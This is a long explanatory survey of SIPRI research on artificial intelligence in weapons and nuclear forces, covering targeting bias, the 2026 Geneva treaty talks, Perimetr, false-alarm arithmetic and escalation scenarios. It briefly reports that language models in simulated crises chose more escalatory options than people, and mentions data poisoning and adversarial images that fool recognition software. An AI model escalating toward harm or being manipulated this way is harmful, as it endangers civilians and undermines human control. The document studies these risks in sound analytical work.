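Design choices can add to bias. Engineers decide which features indicate a threat and what confidence level the software requires to flag someone. A program that gives great weight to carrying a rifle could mark herders as combatants when they are armed to guard their animals.

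Bias can also come from how a system is used. A military may deploy a system in a country it was not trained for, or operators may check alerts about one group less carefully than alerts about another. This can happen both with software that only recommends targets and with weapons that attack by themselves. In June 2025, SIPRI published a comparison of these two kinds of system by Blanchard and Bruun.

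A biased system makes the basic duties of the law of war harder to fulfil, although the law doesn't require perfect software. Distinction depends on recognising who is a civilian, and a proportionality assessment will be wrong if the software undercounts the civilians near a target. The duty of precaution requires planners to do everything feasible to verify a target, so they cannot simply accept the system's label.

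Additional Protocol I also requires parties to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Bo and colleagues note that not all states regard this rule as customary law, and that lawyers have not settled how much doubt is needed to trigger the presumption. A biased program is especially troublesome here because it may give a wrong answer a high confidence score, leaving the operator with no doubt.

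Bias also weakens the accident defence. A one-off malfunction may be impossible to foresee, but testers can look for a repeated pattern of errors. A commander who knows that a system mistakes herders for fighters, and uses it among herders anyway, cannot credibly call the resulting errors unexpected. A state that never looked for such a pattern would find it harder to show that it had taken feasible precautions. Reviewers therefore have a practical reason to measure error rates for different groups of people instead of relying on one overall rate.

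### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Several states want a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. A 2024 SIPRI report, Bruun's *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explores what it might contain. States have pursued the treaty through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus.

Before the parties' review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama pushed for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable with a draft by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution supporting continued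 work on the subject.

By the time an all-night session ended on 21 November, Russian objections had blocked the conference from agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a *Guardian* report. The parties instead adopted a weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might contain no legal obligations.

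Ziegler (2026) describes the same outcome more mildly in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will continue until 2028. The new mandate keeps the consensus rule, so any one of the 128 parties can still block the text.

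## What experts in three regions told SIPRI, 2019–2020

SIPRI's first large project on AI and nuclear weapons began with the hypothesis that AI's effects would differ between the Euro-Atlantic region, East Asia and South Asia. During the two-year project, "Mapping the impact of machine learning and autonomy on strategic stability", SIPRI put the question to experts from each region.

The first workshop took place in Stockholm in May 2018. SIPRI held the second in Beijing that September with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-run think tank, and the third in Colombo in February 2019 with the Pathfinder Foundation. Boulanin and colleagues note in the project's final report that a further workshop in New York brought the regions together. SIPRI also held an event in Seoul with the Swedish embassy to launch the East Asian findings.

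Speakers turned their talks into essays, published in three volumes, all titled *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. Boulanin (2019) edited the Euro-Atlantic volume, with 14 contributors; Saalman (2019) edited the East Asian one, with 13; and Topychkanov (2020) edited the South Asian one, with eight. Several Euro-Atlantic authors drew lessons from the cold war. Some of the Asian essays give reasons to doubt that those lessons apply to every rivalry.

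### Cold war automation and its limits

In Boulanin's volume, John Borrie of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research describes how the two superpowers used automation to make sure they could retaliate, and repeatedly met the limits of their machines. In the 1950s the US Air Force tested SAGE, a computer-controlled defence against Soviet bombers. The Soviet Union then deployed ballistic missiles, which are much harder to shoot down.

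Borrie also describes how an American false alarm in June 1980, caused by a failed chip that cost less than a dollar, nearly reached President Carter. At 2.26 in the morning, officers telephoned his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 220 incoming missiles, then rang again to raise the figure to 2,200. Brzezinski was preparing to tell the president when he learned in a third call that the alarm was false.

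Borrie compares nuclear command to a dumb-bell. One weight is the warning system, the other is the machinery that carries out a decision, and the bar between them is human assessment and judgement. Both weights are already highly automated. He worries that software will spread inwards from both ends until no human judgement is left between them, so that an error in the warning system passes straight into the response. Researchers who study industrial and nuclear accidents had long warned that hidden interactions of this kind can cause unforeseen failures.

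Keeping a human in the loop may not be enough. Borrie cites Bruce Blair, a former US Air Force officer, who argued that missile crews following a preset checklist in a bunker are in effect part of an automated system. The person also needs enough time and information to reassess the situation. Nuclear-armed states keep secret how much room they leave for this, so Borrie cannot measure the danger he describes.

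### Perimetr: four accounts of one system

The three volumes contain at least four descriptions of Perimetr, the Soviet "Dead Hand", and they conflict on how much it leaves to people.

| Author | How the system works | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Borrie | Once leaders enable it, it checks for nuclear explosions and for lost links to the leadership | Duty officers in a bunker receive the authority to launch |
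| Topychkanov | A person or its own sensors can alert it; it then asks the General Staff, the nuclear briefcase and the missile forces' command centres for a yes or no | Authorised people can cancel at any stage; if nobody answers, it starts the retaliation |
| Dmitry Stefanovich | It is one more way of passing on orders, using signal rockets | People stay in the loop at all times; automatic execution is a theoretical possibility |
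| Li Xiang | It launches missiles when its sensors detect a nuclear attack | None mentioned |

Borrie and Topychkanov disagree even about what to call Russia's nuclear retaliation system. Borrie uses "Dead Hand" for the whole system and "Perimetr" for the rockets that broadcast the launch order. Topychkanov, a SIPRI researcher who contributed a chapter on Russia to Boulanin's volume, calls the whole system "Perimetr" and avoids "Dead Hand" because Russian open sources do not support that name.

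The outline of the system's history is fairly well established. According to Topychkanov, the Soviet government decided to develop it in 1974, two years after a treaty with the United States restricted missile defences. Russia froze it in 1995, ten years after it entered service, but did not dismantle it. In 2011 Sergei Karakayev, commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, confirmed that it was working again, but officials have never explained why they revived it.

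Accounts differ on how much the system can do by itself. Valery Yarynich, a former officer of the rocket forces and the General Staff, said in a 2009 interview that it had its full capacity and was continuously being upgraded. According to *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a standard reference book, the full version was never activated and only the command rockets operated. Boulanin calls the revived system "fully automated" in the introduction, whereas Topychkanov's chapter describes a system in which people can intervene throughout. The safest reading is that Russia has a system for getting a launch order through after a devastating attack, and that outsiders do not know whether it can act without a human order.

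Perimetr could in theory make a crisis less dangerous, because leaders who are certain that their own forces will retaliate can wait to see whether a warning is real. Borrie reports that this was the Soviet reasoning. But the Soviet Union kept Perimetr secret from the United States, so the system could not deter an American first strike.

Topychkanov doubts that Perimetr still serves its original purpose of mass retaliation. The Soviet Union had about 39,200 warheads in 1985. Russia had an estimated 6,850 in 2018, of which 1,420 were operationally deployed, and an American first strike would destroy some of those. In November 2018 Victor Esin, a former chief of staff of the rocket forces, said that Perimetr would become ineffective if the United States again put intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Topychkanov infers that Russia might turn to plans for limited, pre-emptive nuclear strikes,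 which would need less automation in command and more autonomy in the weapons. His inference depends on how much retaliation is enough, since even a few dozen surviving warheads could destroy many cities, which might be enough to deter a rival.

### Poseidon

One such weapon could be Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with intercontinental range. President Vladimir Putin presented it in March 2018. Russian media reported that underwater trials of its propulsion system began late that year, and in April 2019 the state agency TASS reported that Russia had launched the first submarine meant to carry it. At the time, Russia planned to commission the drone by the end of 2027.

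Poseidon's performance and mission were less certain. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote that the drone could dive to 1,000 metres and wait off an enemy coast indefinitely. Vasily Kashin, in Saalman's volume, expected that one of its missions would be to deliver nuclear weapons and so strengthen Russia's ability to retaliate. Stefanovich, in Topychkanov's volume, questioned this "popular belief" and suggested that Poseidon might gather information or lay mines instead. All three wrote before the drone entered service. The descriptions they relied on came largely from Russian officials and leaks, and may have been meant to impress foreign governments.

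It is also unclear how much the drone would decide for itself. Topychkanov writes that people should in theory supervise it from start to finish, through antennas that it trails. In a war, however, the drone might lose the link, and keeping the link open could give away its position. If it lost contact, it would continue with a nuclear reactor and perhaps a warhead on board, and nobody could recall it. This problem exists whether the steering software is simple or advanced. Stefanovich says only that AI "seems to be a useful solution" for such a vehicle, which does not show that Poseidon uses it.

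### Why insecure states automate

Horowitz argues in Boulanin's volume that the more vulnerable a state believes its second-strike forces to be, the more willing it will be to automate. A state that fears losing its leaders or missiles in the first minutes of an attack has the most to gain from machines that react quickly or keep working when communications fail.

He supports this by comparing statements by two officers. In 2016 Robin Rand, the American general in charge of nuclear bombers, wanted the new B-21 to have a crew, especially for nuclear missions. In 2012 the commander of Russia's long-range aviation said that Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber by the 2040s. The contrast fits the theory, but two statements are weak evidence. The theory is also hard to test because it depends on how secure leaders feel, which they seldom reveal.

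Horowitz thinks automation has benefits as well as risks. Software can take over repetitive tasks that tired, angry or distracted people do badly. It can spot patterns in warning data sooner, which gives leaders more time, and it can provide a backup for sending orders. But he also notes that it is unreliable in unfamiliar conditions and carries a risk of automation bias.

Horowitz sees the greatest danger in conventional war. If one side's autonomous weapons can win battles faster than people can follow, the other side may fear losing its nuclear forces or its leadership before it can react. It could respond by adopting launch on warning, giving commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons or, in the worst and least likely case, striking first. Horowitz points out that the danger in this chain of events comes from speed, so hypersonic missiles could have the same effect without AI.

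### China and the attack that nobody detects

Much of the Euro-Atlantic discussion concerns false positives, such as the alarm Petrov rejected. In her chapter of the East Asian volume, Saalman, an American specialist on China, argues that Chinese analysts worry much more about a false negative, an attack their systems miss. She bases her account of Chinese research on 904 Chinese-language technical and strategic texts.

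Chinese analysts pay close attention to the American systems they expect China to face, which are designed to strike quickly, precisely and undetected. These include spaceplanes and Conventional Prompt Global Strike, a programme for hitting distant targets at short notice with non-nuclear weapons. The analysts also consider China's early warning deficient. If it failed to detect such an attack, China could lose the forces it needs to retaliate. Saalman finds similar misgivings in Russia.

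A state that fears missing a real attack will want software that can pick out faint or unusual signals. It will also want to respond faster, perhaps by launching on warning, which is a reason to hand more of the assessment to machines. Saalman warns that these efforts to prevent false negatives could produce a false positive.

Saalman also writes that China might feel safer with better sensors and confidence in its ability to retaliate. The risk comes mainly from tying those sensors to an automatic response.

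Li Xiang, a Chinese contributor, describes the same insecurity in terms of "first-strike uncertainty". China has kept a small force of mobile missiles and relies on an enemy being unsure it could destroy them all. If the United States used software to learn the missiles' routes and launch sites, that uncertainty would disappear. China would have to put its weapons on higher alert, and both sides would be more inclined to strike first.

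Li cites a 2017 experiment at the University of Missouri as evidence. Researchers trained a deep-learning model on 2,200 satellite images of surface-to-air missile sites. The model then found such sites in China with about 90 per cent accuracy in 42 minutes, a task that would have taken a person almost 60 hours. But an air defence site with a recognisable layout is easier to find than a missile on a lorry that can drive away or hide in a tunnel. Li acknowledges that the model struggled with camouflage. He also sees one benefit, since a navy that can identify nuclear-armed submarines is less likely to sink one by mistake in a conventional battle.

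Chinese engineers' writing is an uncertain guide to what their government will do. The phrase "rapid response" appeared in China's 2015 military strategy but not in the 2019 version, though Saalman still finds the idea in technical work. She also reports that these texts hardly ever discuss keeping a human in the loop, perhaps because the engineers regarded that as a matter for someone else. Li states plainly that people must keep ultimate control of nuclear weapons. Another Chinese expert, Jiang Tianjiao, thinks AI's strategic importance has probably been exaggerated, because people and their political aims still decide wars.

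### India, Pakistan and China

India raised the subject long before the Colombo workshop. In 1988, ten years before India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, India told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that command systems were "in danger of becoming increasingly automated".

The two countries share a border, so a missile fired by one could reach the other within minutes. A land-based missile flying between Russia and the United States would take about half an hour. Even excellent software could not give leaders much time to check a warning. Keeping the weapons at low readiness in peacetime provides some safety, and Topychkanov says optimists cite this practice as a reason to think nuclear war is highly unlikely. But a state will hesitate to leave its weapons unready if it thinks a rival's drones and image-recognition software can find them.

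India and Pakistan both say they want only a "credible minimum" deterrent, but they mean different things by it. India wants to prevent the use of weapons of mass destruction and has promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Pakistan also wants to deter a major conventional attack by India, and it adjusts its deployments to the risk that India will destroy or intercept its missiles. Many experts doubt India's no-first-use promise because India is building missile defences and, when Topychkanov wrote, lacked an effective submarine force for retaliation. AI that improved Indian surveillance or missile defence would therefore look threatening to Pakistan, whatever India intended.

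India measures itself against both China and Pakistan. It would like to limit China's arsenal, but China shows no interest in exchanging data with it. Pakistan would like an arms control agreement with India, but India is unlikely to want one. A system that India buys with China in mind can still alarm Pakistan, and an agreement between any two of the three countries would leave out a rival of at least one of them.

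Topychkanov described an escalation ladder for the region that starts with rivalry, moves through covert operations or surgical strikes, then conventional war, then full mobilisation, and ends with nuclear use. In past crises, nuclear signalling could begin with surgical strikes or earlier. In 2020 he gave AI only a supporting role on this ladder because none of the three states had gone far in adding it to strategic weapons.

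The Indian analyst Kritika Roy likewise expected India's cautious procurement to delay AI in its most critical systems for many years, although a defence ministry task force's 2018 recommendations had included the nuclear field. The Pakistani contributor, Saima Aman Sial, thought AI could improve early warning and make deterrence more credible, but on balance she was worried about its use in nuclear systems.

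More recent work suggests that conventional forces have adopted AI before nuclear forces. Khan (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, writes that AI does not run nuclear launch systems in India or Pakistan, but that both countries are rapidly adding it to conventional systems. This can shorten the time for decisions and make it easier to deny responsibility for an attack. Sethi (2026) warns that military AI has revived the fear of a "splendid first strike", which would leave the victim unable to retaliate.

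### Shared worries and local ones

Contributors in all three regions worried that second-strike forces could become vulnerable, and many expected the threat to come from non-nuclear technology. Maaike Verbruggen, who co-wrote SIPRI's 2017 survey, gives the fullest list of such threats in Topychkanov's volume. Software can help find submarines and mobile launchers, and it can guide conventional weapons accurately enough to attack hardened silos, which once required a nuclear warhead to attack. Contributors to each volume also worried that a state may react to what it believes a rival's AI can do, even if that belief is wrong.

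Other concerns were regional. Japanese and South Korean contributors considered the American promise to defend their countries with nuclear weapons. Arie Koichi of Japan thought AI could undermine that promise. Some East Asian experts hoped AI would help weaker states catch up, for instance through swarms of cheap drones. South Asian contributors considered cross-border terrorism and limited conflicts fought below the nuclear threshold.

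These differences may affect how well the proposed remedies work. When SIPRI released the first volume, Boulanin and colleagues stressed that AI aggravates familiar cold war risks, for which solutions already exist. Those in the volume include promises of no first use and lower alert levels. China and India have both long promised no first use, yet Chinese analysts still fear a disarming strike and Pakistan still plans for the possibility of one. The cold war superpowers also had rough parity and treaties that limited their arsenals. India and Pakistan have a military hotline, give advance notice of missile tests and exchange lists of nuclear sites every year, but Topychkanov notes that none of these agreements provides for verification.

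The volumes reflect views from their regions less fully than their regional labels suggest. Two of the eight contributors to the South Asian volume were Indian and one was Pakistani. No North Korean wrote for the East Asian volume, so a South Korean and a Chinese author described North Korea's programmes. The contributors wrote in a personal capacity, and Boulanin says that the Euro-Atlantic essays do not represent national or official opinions.

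Some of the experts had official ties, which could both inform and limit what they said. Saalman observes that the Japanese experts, who held military and official positions, focused on China, Russia and the United States, and she could not tell how far this reflected Japanese policy. Topychkanov writes that researchers in India and Pakistan generally avoid writing about how their own country might come to use nuclear weapons or lose control of them, because others may accuse them of exposing its weaknesses.

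## SIPRI's 2020 report on how AI could affect nuclear risk

SIPRI's regional volumes collected expert opinions that often conflicted. In June 2020 five SIPRI researchers (Boulanin, Saalman, Topychkanov, Fei Su and Moa Peldán Carlsson) published their own assessment in the project's final report. They argued that AI could make nuclear war more likely in some regions and less likely in others, and that a state's AI programme could unsettle rival states long before producing a working weapon. They did not expect AI to start a nuclear war by itself.

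Boulanin and colleagues used "AI" to mean machine learning and the autonomous systems it makes possible. They considered only narrow AI, software that works reliably on the task its engineers built it for, because they thought general AI would remain science fiction for the foreseeable future.

### Where AI could enter nuclear forces

| Use | Possible gain | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning and surveillance | Leaders learn more, sooner | The software misreads unfamiliar data, or an enemy feeds it false data |
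| Command and control | Better protection against jamming; backup communications | Nobody can predict what learned software will do in a new kind of crisis |
| Delivery of weapons | Longer missions, better navigation, and the option of recalling a drone | An armed vehicle malfunctions, or an enemy hacks or deceives it |
| Protection of nuclear sites | Robots keep watch without tiring | Intruders fool the sensors |
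| Conventional strikes | Weapons get through strong defences | A rival fears for its nuclear forces |
| Missile defence | Faster and more accurate tracking | A rival doubts that its missiles would get through |
| Cyber operations | Software finds unknown malicious programs | The same methods help an attacker break into command systems |

Boulanin and colleagues saw major promise for AI in early warning and surveillance. A drone could analyse its own pictures and report unusual movements of troops or missiles. Other software could compare many kinds of intelligence for signs that an enemy was preparing to attack. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, also expected automated processing to help operators tell threats from false cues.

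The weakness of such software is that it finds correlations between groups of pixels without any concept of a missile. In one experiment that the report cites, changes too small for a human to see made an image-recognition program mislabel a picture completely. In another, a program identified meaningless images as familiar objects with more than 99 per cent confidence. An enemy could exploit this weakness through "data poisoning", which means tampering with the examples the software learns from.

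SIPRI's 2020 report forecast little near-term change in nuclear command and control. Much of it was already automated, and engineers could automate more of it with ordinary rules that people can read. Nearly all the experts opposed using machine learning for this purpose, although two Americans, Lowther and McGiffin, had called in August 2019 for a fully automated system based on it. A more modest use would be long-endurance drones that relay launch orders when satellites fail.

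Drones could also carry nuclear weapons. Leaders cannot call back a ballistic missile, but they could send an unmanned bomber on patrol during a crisis and later order it home, which would give them more time to decide. A solar-powered Airbus drone stayed in the air for 26 days in 2018. But recalling a drone depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam. The US Air Force doubted that unmanned aircraft could carry out nuclear strikes without new safeguards.

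In conventional strikes and missile defence, the danger comes from software that works as intended. A defence system that learns to tell an airliner from a strategic bomber is safer for passengers, but it may also stop more of a rival's retaliation. American officials use the term "left-of-launch" for operations that disable a missile before it leaves the ground, for example by a cyberattack. A state that expects such an attack has a reason to launch its missiles early.

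### Why most alarms about a rare event are false

Better software can reduce the number of false alarms, but it is still very hard to make an alarm about a rare event trustworthy. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a program assesses warning data 100,000 times a year, or about once every five minutes, and that one real attack comes per century. Suppose also that the program detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in only one of every 10,000 assessments.

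Over a century it makes 10 million assessments and raises about 1,000 false alarms, against one true alarm at most. The chance that a given alarm is real is therefore about one in 1,000, although the program gives the right answer 99.99 per cent of the time. The general formula is:

P(attack, given an alarm) = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the chance of an attack at any one assessment (one in 10 million), d is the share of attacks the program detects (0.99), and f is its false-alarm rate (one in 10,000). Because p is so small, f dominates the result.

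People tend to look at f and forget p, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* cites security expert Bruce Schneier's estimate that searching phone records and social networks for terrorists would produce tens of millions of false alarms for every real threat. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports this problem in a program built to detect malicious computer commands. The program produced far more false alarms than expected, and the paper warns that suppressing them could make it miss real attacks.

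If engineers made the warning program's false-alarm rate a hundred times lower, it would raise about ten false alarms a century, and an alarm would have roughly a one in eleven chance of being real. This would be a great improvement, but officers might then see only one or two alarms in a career, which would make automation bias more likely even though each alarm would still probably be false.

A second, independent check helps more. American early warning already relies on two kinds of sensor, which War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls "dual phenomenology". A radar program could be required to confirm the original program's alarm. If each had the original error rate of one in 10,000 and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong at once only once in 100 million assessments, or once in a thousand years. About nine in ten alarms from the pair would be real. The chance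 of missing an attack would be slightly higher, since both programs must detect it.

But programs trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. If the second program repeats one in 100 of the first's false alarms, the chance that an alarm is real falls back to about one in eleven. This supports the SIPRI researchers' advice to train redundant programs on different data sets.

The chance of an attack also changes with politics. If leaders put it at 1 per cent during a week of crisis, an alarm from the original single program would have about a 5 per cent chance of being real, about fifty times the chance for the same alarm in a quiet year.

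The same arithmetic applies to old software, so none of this is an argument for keeping it. *When the world's at stake* considers an AI adviser that could give leaders strong evidence that an alert is false. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes an optimistic case in which AI reduces both false alarms and missed attacks, and a pessimistic one in which it makes nuclear systems more dangerous. The outcome depends largely on whether the new software checks the existing sensors independently or repeats their mistakes.

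### Fear of what a rival might build

A technology can reduce stability even if it is accurate and well tested. Boulanin and colleagues describe a security dilemma, in which one state's effort to make itself safer makes another feel less safe. AI makes this worse because it is software. Satellites can count missile silos, but nobody can see from outside whether a drone is autonomous or how an air defence system chooses its targets, so a rival has to guess and may guess wrong.

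Nuclear-armed submarines show how this could happen. They are the hardest nuclear forces to destroy because an enemy does not know where they are. Some analysts fear that swarms of cheap sea drones will find them, but naval experts were extremely sceptical because seawater muffles and distorts the signals that sensors need. A drone could more plausibly watch a narrow passage that submarines must use to reach their patrol areas. This should worry China, France, India and the United Kingdom most, since they have few such submarines.

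Those states would have to decide how to respond years before they knew whether the drones worked. They could join the AI competition, perhaps lowering their safety standards to keep up, or build more nuclear weapons. China or India could abandon its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. A frightened state could also put its weapons on higher alert or automate its retaliation. Boulanin and colleagues thought that AI alone was unlikely to lead a state to raise its alert level, and that no major power would seriously consider fully automating retaliation. They were less sure about North Korea, and pointed out that no agreement forbids automation.

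AI could also have the opposite effect if it benefits the weaker side. A state that can hide its forces better, or detect an attack more reliably, has less reason to fire at the first doubtful signal. Its stronger rival also has less hope of disarming it, so both sides may accept that neither can win. Boulanin and colleagues therefore expected AI to be most destabilising where it widened an existing gap between rivals.

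This more hopeful case is weaker because the states with the most to gain are also the most tempted to use software before it is safe, and they may struggle to obtain it. Chernavskikh (2024), in SIPRI's *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the United States and its allies account for 92 per cent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain, while Russia depends on imported chips. The gap matters less for the simpler machine learning that most armed forces use, which needs much less computing power.

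### How a crisis could turn nuclear

The workshop participants discussed accidental, inadvertent and deliberate routes to nuclear war. In their accidental scenario, a modern version of the Petrov false alarm, a machine-learning system wrongly reports an attack and leaders have minutes to respond. Some participants expected officers to trust the new system too much because it performed better than the old one. A Russian expert replied that "Petrov incidents actually happen all the time" and that nuclear states cross-check their systems for this reason. Others doubted that a poor or insecure state would be as careful.

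The report's most detailed scenario of inadvertent escalation starts near Murmansk, a major Russian naval base. A non-nuclear American ally loses control of an unarmed underwater drone and does not tell Washington. Russian sensors detect an object that could be a submarine or an autonomous torpedo, and Russia puts its naval and air forces on high alert. American sensors detect the change, and the United States raises its own alert level, so tensions escalate even though both governments have acted reasonably given what they know.

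Drones can also make an incident less serious. In December 2016 China seized an American underwater drone and returned it about a week later, with little damage to relations. Boulanin and colleagues note that seizing a crewed submarine would have been much more serious. They found the drone scenario implausible for India and Pakistan, partly because both countries were only beginning to adopt armed drones.

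In another inadvertent scenario, someone circulates fake videos of American soldiers dying in a chemical attack in Syria, followed by fakes of American nuclear forces going on alert. The participants thought such a campaign would need considerable skill and data and that intelligence agencies would eventually expose it, but it could still raise tension very quickly.

In the first deliberate scenario, a state strikes because its software predicts that an enemy is about to attack. The participants saw many flaws in this scenario. The software would have no modern examples to learn from, since nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and wargames reproduce their designers' assumptions. The participants thought it more plausible that a state losing a conventional war would turn to nuclear weapons. AI might have helped its enemy gain an advantage, but so would many other factors.

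Besides AI, each scenario requires a political crisis, poor communication, forces already on alert, or several of these. Boulanin and colleagues therefore concluded that it was hard to imagine AI alone triggering nuclear use "in the current geopolitical context". They based this on expert discussion and assigned no probabilities. Their conclusion does not rule out AI causing a crisis to escalate to nuclear use when it would otherwise have passed. They considered it too early to determine AI's net effect on nuclear risk, a more cautious position than the headline of SIPRI's press release, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*.

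### The four recommendations

Boulanin and colleagues recommended four measures, which states could take one after another or together:

1. Raise awareness, so that officials, companies and researchers in different regions share a vocabulary and a realistic idea of the danger.
2. Increase transparency, for example by publishing military AI policies and explaining how AI fits into plans for nuclear modernisation.
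3. Work together on common problems such as testing AI systems, and on uses that benefit everyone, including the verification of arms control.
4. Discuss, and if possible agree on, concrete limits to AI in nuclear forces.

The clearest candidate for a ban was fully automated nuclear command, which made all the workshop participants uncomfortable. A ban would be difficult to verify, because inspectors would have to read the code and no nuclear-armed state is likely to let them. The researchers also singled out three safeguards that a government can adopt without waiting for its rivals. States should test new systems thoroughly, use more than one type of sensor with different recognition software, and have trained people check the results.

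The researchers also wanted every nuclear-armed state to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, though some Russian and American participants disagreed. There has been the least progress on the fourth recommendation. SIPRI (2025) found that governments had launched few initiatives specifically on AI in nuclear forces.

### How the forecasts have aged

Boulanin and colleagues expected nuclear forces to adopt AI in a "slow and steady" way, as armed forces usually adopt new technology. They also wrote that the latest advances would take "many years, if not decades" to become military capabilities. The second prediction was wrong because by 2024, as Chernavskikh notes, armed forces were using machine learning in the wars in Gaza and Ukraine.

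AI adoption has been slow and steady in some parts of the nuclear system, but surveillance and submarine hunting have moved quickly. In one year, the US Navy and the Pentagon's innovation unit developed a system to detect underwater threats by adding commercial machine learning to existing underwater drones. India planned 50 surveillance satellites with AI. France was using AI to analyse underwater sound, and Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States were exploring the same method to track Chinese submarines. Chernavskikh cautions that none of the projects he lists amounted to a fully operational advanced AI capability.

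He gives no example of a state using deep learning to decide on a nuclear launch. This is only weak evidence that none does, because governments keep such programmes secret, but they have good reasons to be cautious. Russian defence ministry researchers regard opaque and unreliable models as a major obstacle to using AI in the country's missile forces. The CIA's chief technology officer suggested treating generative AI like a "crazy, drunk friend". Some experts expect nuclear systems to keep using rule-based software because the consequences of failure are so severe.

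Su and colleagues wrote in 2025 that military AI was developing "at a rapid pace", including its integration into nuclear and nuclear-related systems. Nuclear-related systems can include surveillance. On the public evidence, the 2020 forecast has been right about command and control but wrong about the systems around it. That is only partly reassuring, because Boulanin and colleagues had argued that improvements in those surrounding systems alone could make a rival fear losing its ability to retaliate.

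The report's doubts about predicting an attack have lasted better. Chernavskikh also points to a lack of data on real nuclear crises, and says states deliberately keep their red lines vague, which would make them hard for a program to interpret. An American company, Rhombus Power, claims to have warned government customers of imminent North Korean missile launches. This does not solve the problem, because North Korea's frequent missile tests provide examples, while nobody has comparable data on nuclear attacks.

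The assumption that only narrow AI mattered is out of date. Chernavskikh wrote his paper largely because of foundation models, which developers train on huge amounts of data and can then adapt to many tasks. Large language models are one kind. By 2024 the American armed forces were testing them for summarising documents and for wargames, and China was reportedly using one in combat simulations. Similar models produce images, sound and video, so a forger no longer needs the skills that the workshop participants thought would limit fake videos. Intelligence agencies may still expose a fake, but perhaps not before leaders have to respond to it.

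The nuclear forces have changed too. In 2020 only Russia and the United States had weapons ready to launch within minutes, and China and India reportedly kept their warheads separate from their missiles. SIPRI's 2026 figures, which The Wire reports, suggest that both countries may now occasionally mount a few warheads on missiles in peacetime. China had also loaded hundreds of missiles into new silos by January 2026, according to Defence Industry Europe.

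China's nuclear posture now includes launching a counterstrike on early warning of an attack, so a false alarm there could have consequences that the 2020 report associated mainly with Russia and the United States. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* shows that Chinese experts are aware of this risk. In the army's newspaper in 2021, one of them cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation.

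The judgement that AI alone would not trigger nuclear use depended on the politics of 2020, and several of the other conditions for escalation have since become more common. New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. According to SIPRI (2026), armed conflicts between states rose from three in 2024 to six in 2025, including one between India and Pakistan.

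## SIPRI's 2025 study of escalation from non-nuclear military AI

In their June 2025 paper for SIPRI, Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that AI can push a conventional war towards nuclear use even if no state puts AI in its nuclear forces. Governments that promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons usually mean the decision to use them, while Chernavskikh and Palayer look at what happens before that decision.

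The study excludes AI in nuclear command and in nuclear delivery vehicles such as Russia's Poseidon drone. It covers AI in the rest of the armed forces, and its main concerns are software that advises commanders and autonomy in conventional weapons that could destroy nuclear forces. The paper is short and conceptual, builds on published research, and gives no probabilities. How far its conclusions can be trusted therefore depends largely on whether real events support them.

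### Entanglement

Conventional uses of AI can affect nuclear risk because of entanglement, where the same systems serve both nuclear and non-nuclear purposes. American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for both kinds of attack and can also trigger missile defences. Chernavskikh and Palayer imagine a state using AI to carry out a sophisticated cyberattack on such a space system. The victim might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

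Russia's Iskander system fires short-range ballistic and cruise missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. An opponent who detects a missile in flight may not know which type it is carrying. Destroying an Iskander launcher to protect troops may also mean destroying part of Russia's nuclear force.

These dangers existed before AI, but Chernavskikh and Palayer expect AI to make them worse, especially if it convinces both the attacker and the victim that such an attack would work.

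### How advice from software could lead to escalation

Decision-support systems can describe a situation, predict what will happen next or recommend what to do. Suppose two nuclear-armed states are fighting a conventional war and one moves its missile launchers out of their garrison. The other state's descriptive software shows the movement in red at the top of the commander's screen and doesn't mention that the same unit moves every spring. The layout and wording suggest a threat even though the software has recommended nothing.

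The commander then asks a predictive system what the movement means. Software is good at predictions that rest on physics, such as where a ballistic missile will land. Intentions are harder to predict, because launchers about to fire may look the same as launchers hiding from an attack. Chernavskikh and Palayer borrow a distinction between puzzles, which more data can solve, and mysteries, which more data may not solve. Deterrence depends heavily on mysteries, such as a rival's resolve.

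Finally, a prescriptive system recommends destroying the launchers before they disperse. If the model is opaque, the commander cannot tell whether the recommendation rests on strong evidence or on a quirk in the training data. A system that converses fluently may also seem more capable than it is. In fictional crises, language models have often chosen more escalatory options than people have.

Automation bias does the most harm in a fast-moving war, when a commander may have minutes rather than a day to question a system's output. Chernavskikh and Palayer point out that even officers who fully understand a system may be unable to check its output when there is too much data or too little time. In those conditions, a person still approves each step but cannot exercise judgement.

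Automation bias does not always favour escalation, a point the paper leaves largely undeveloped. An officer who trusts a machine too much will also trust it when it reports no threat. The bias makes war more likely only if the software tends to overstate threats. That is plausible, since designers who fear missing an attack will accept more false alarms, but it depends on how they build the system.

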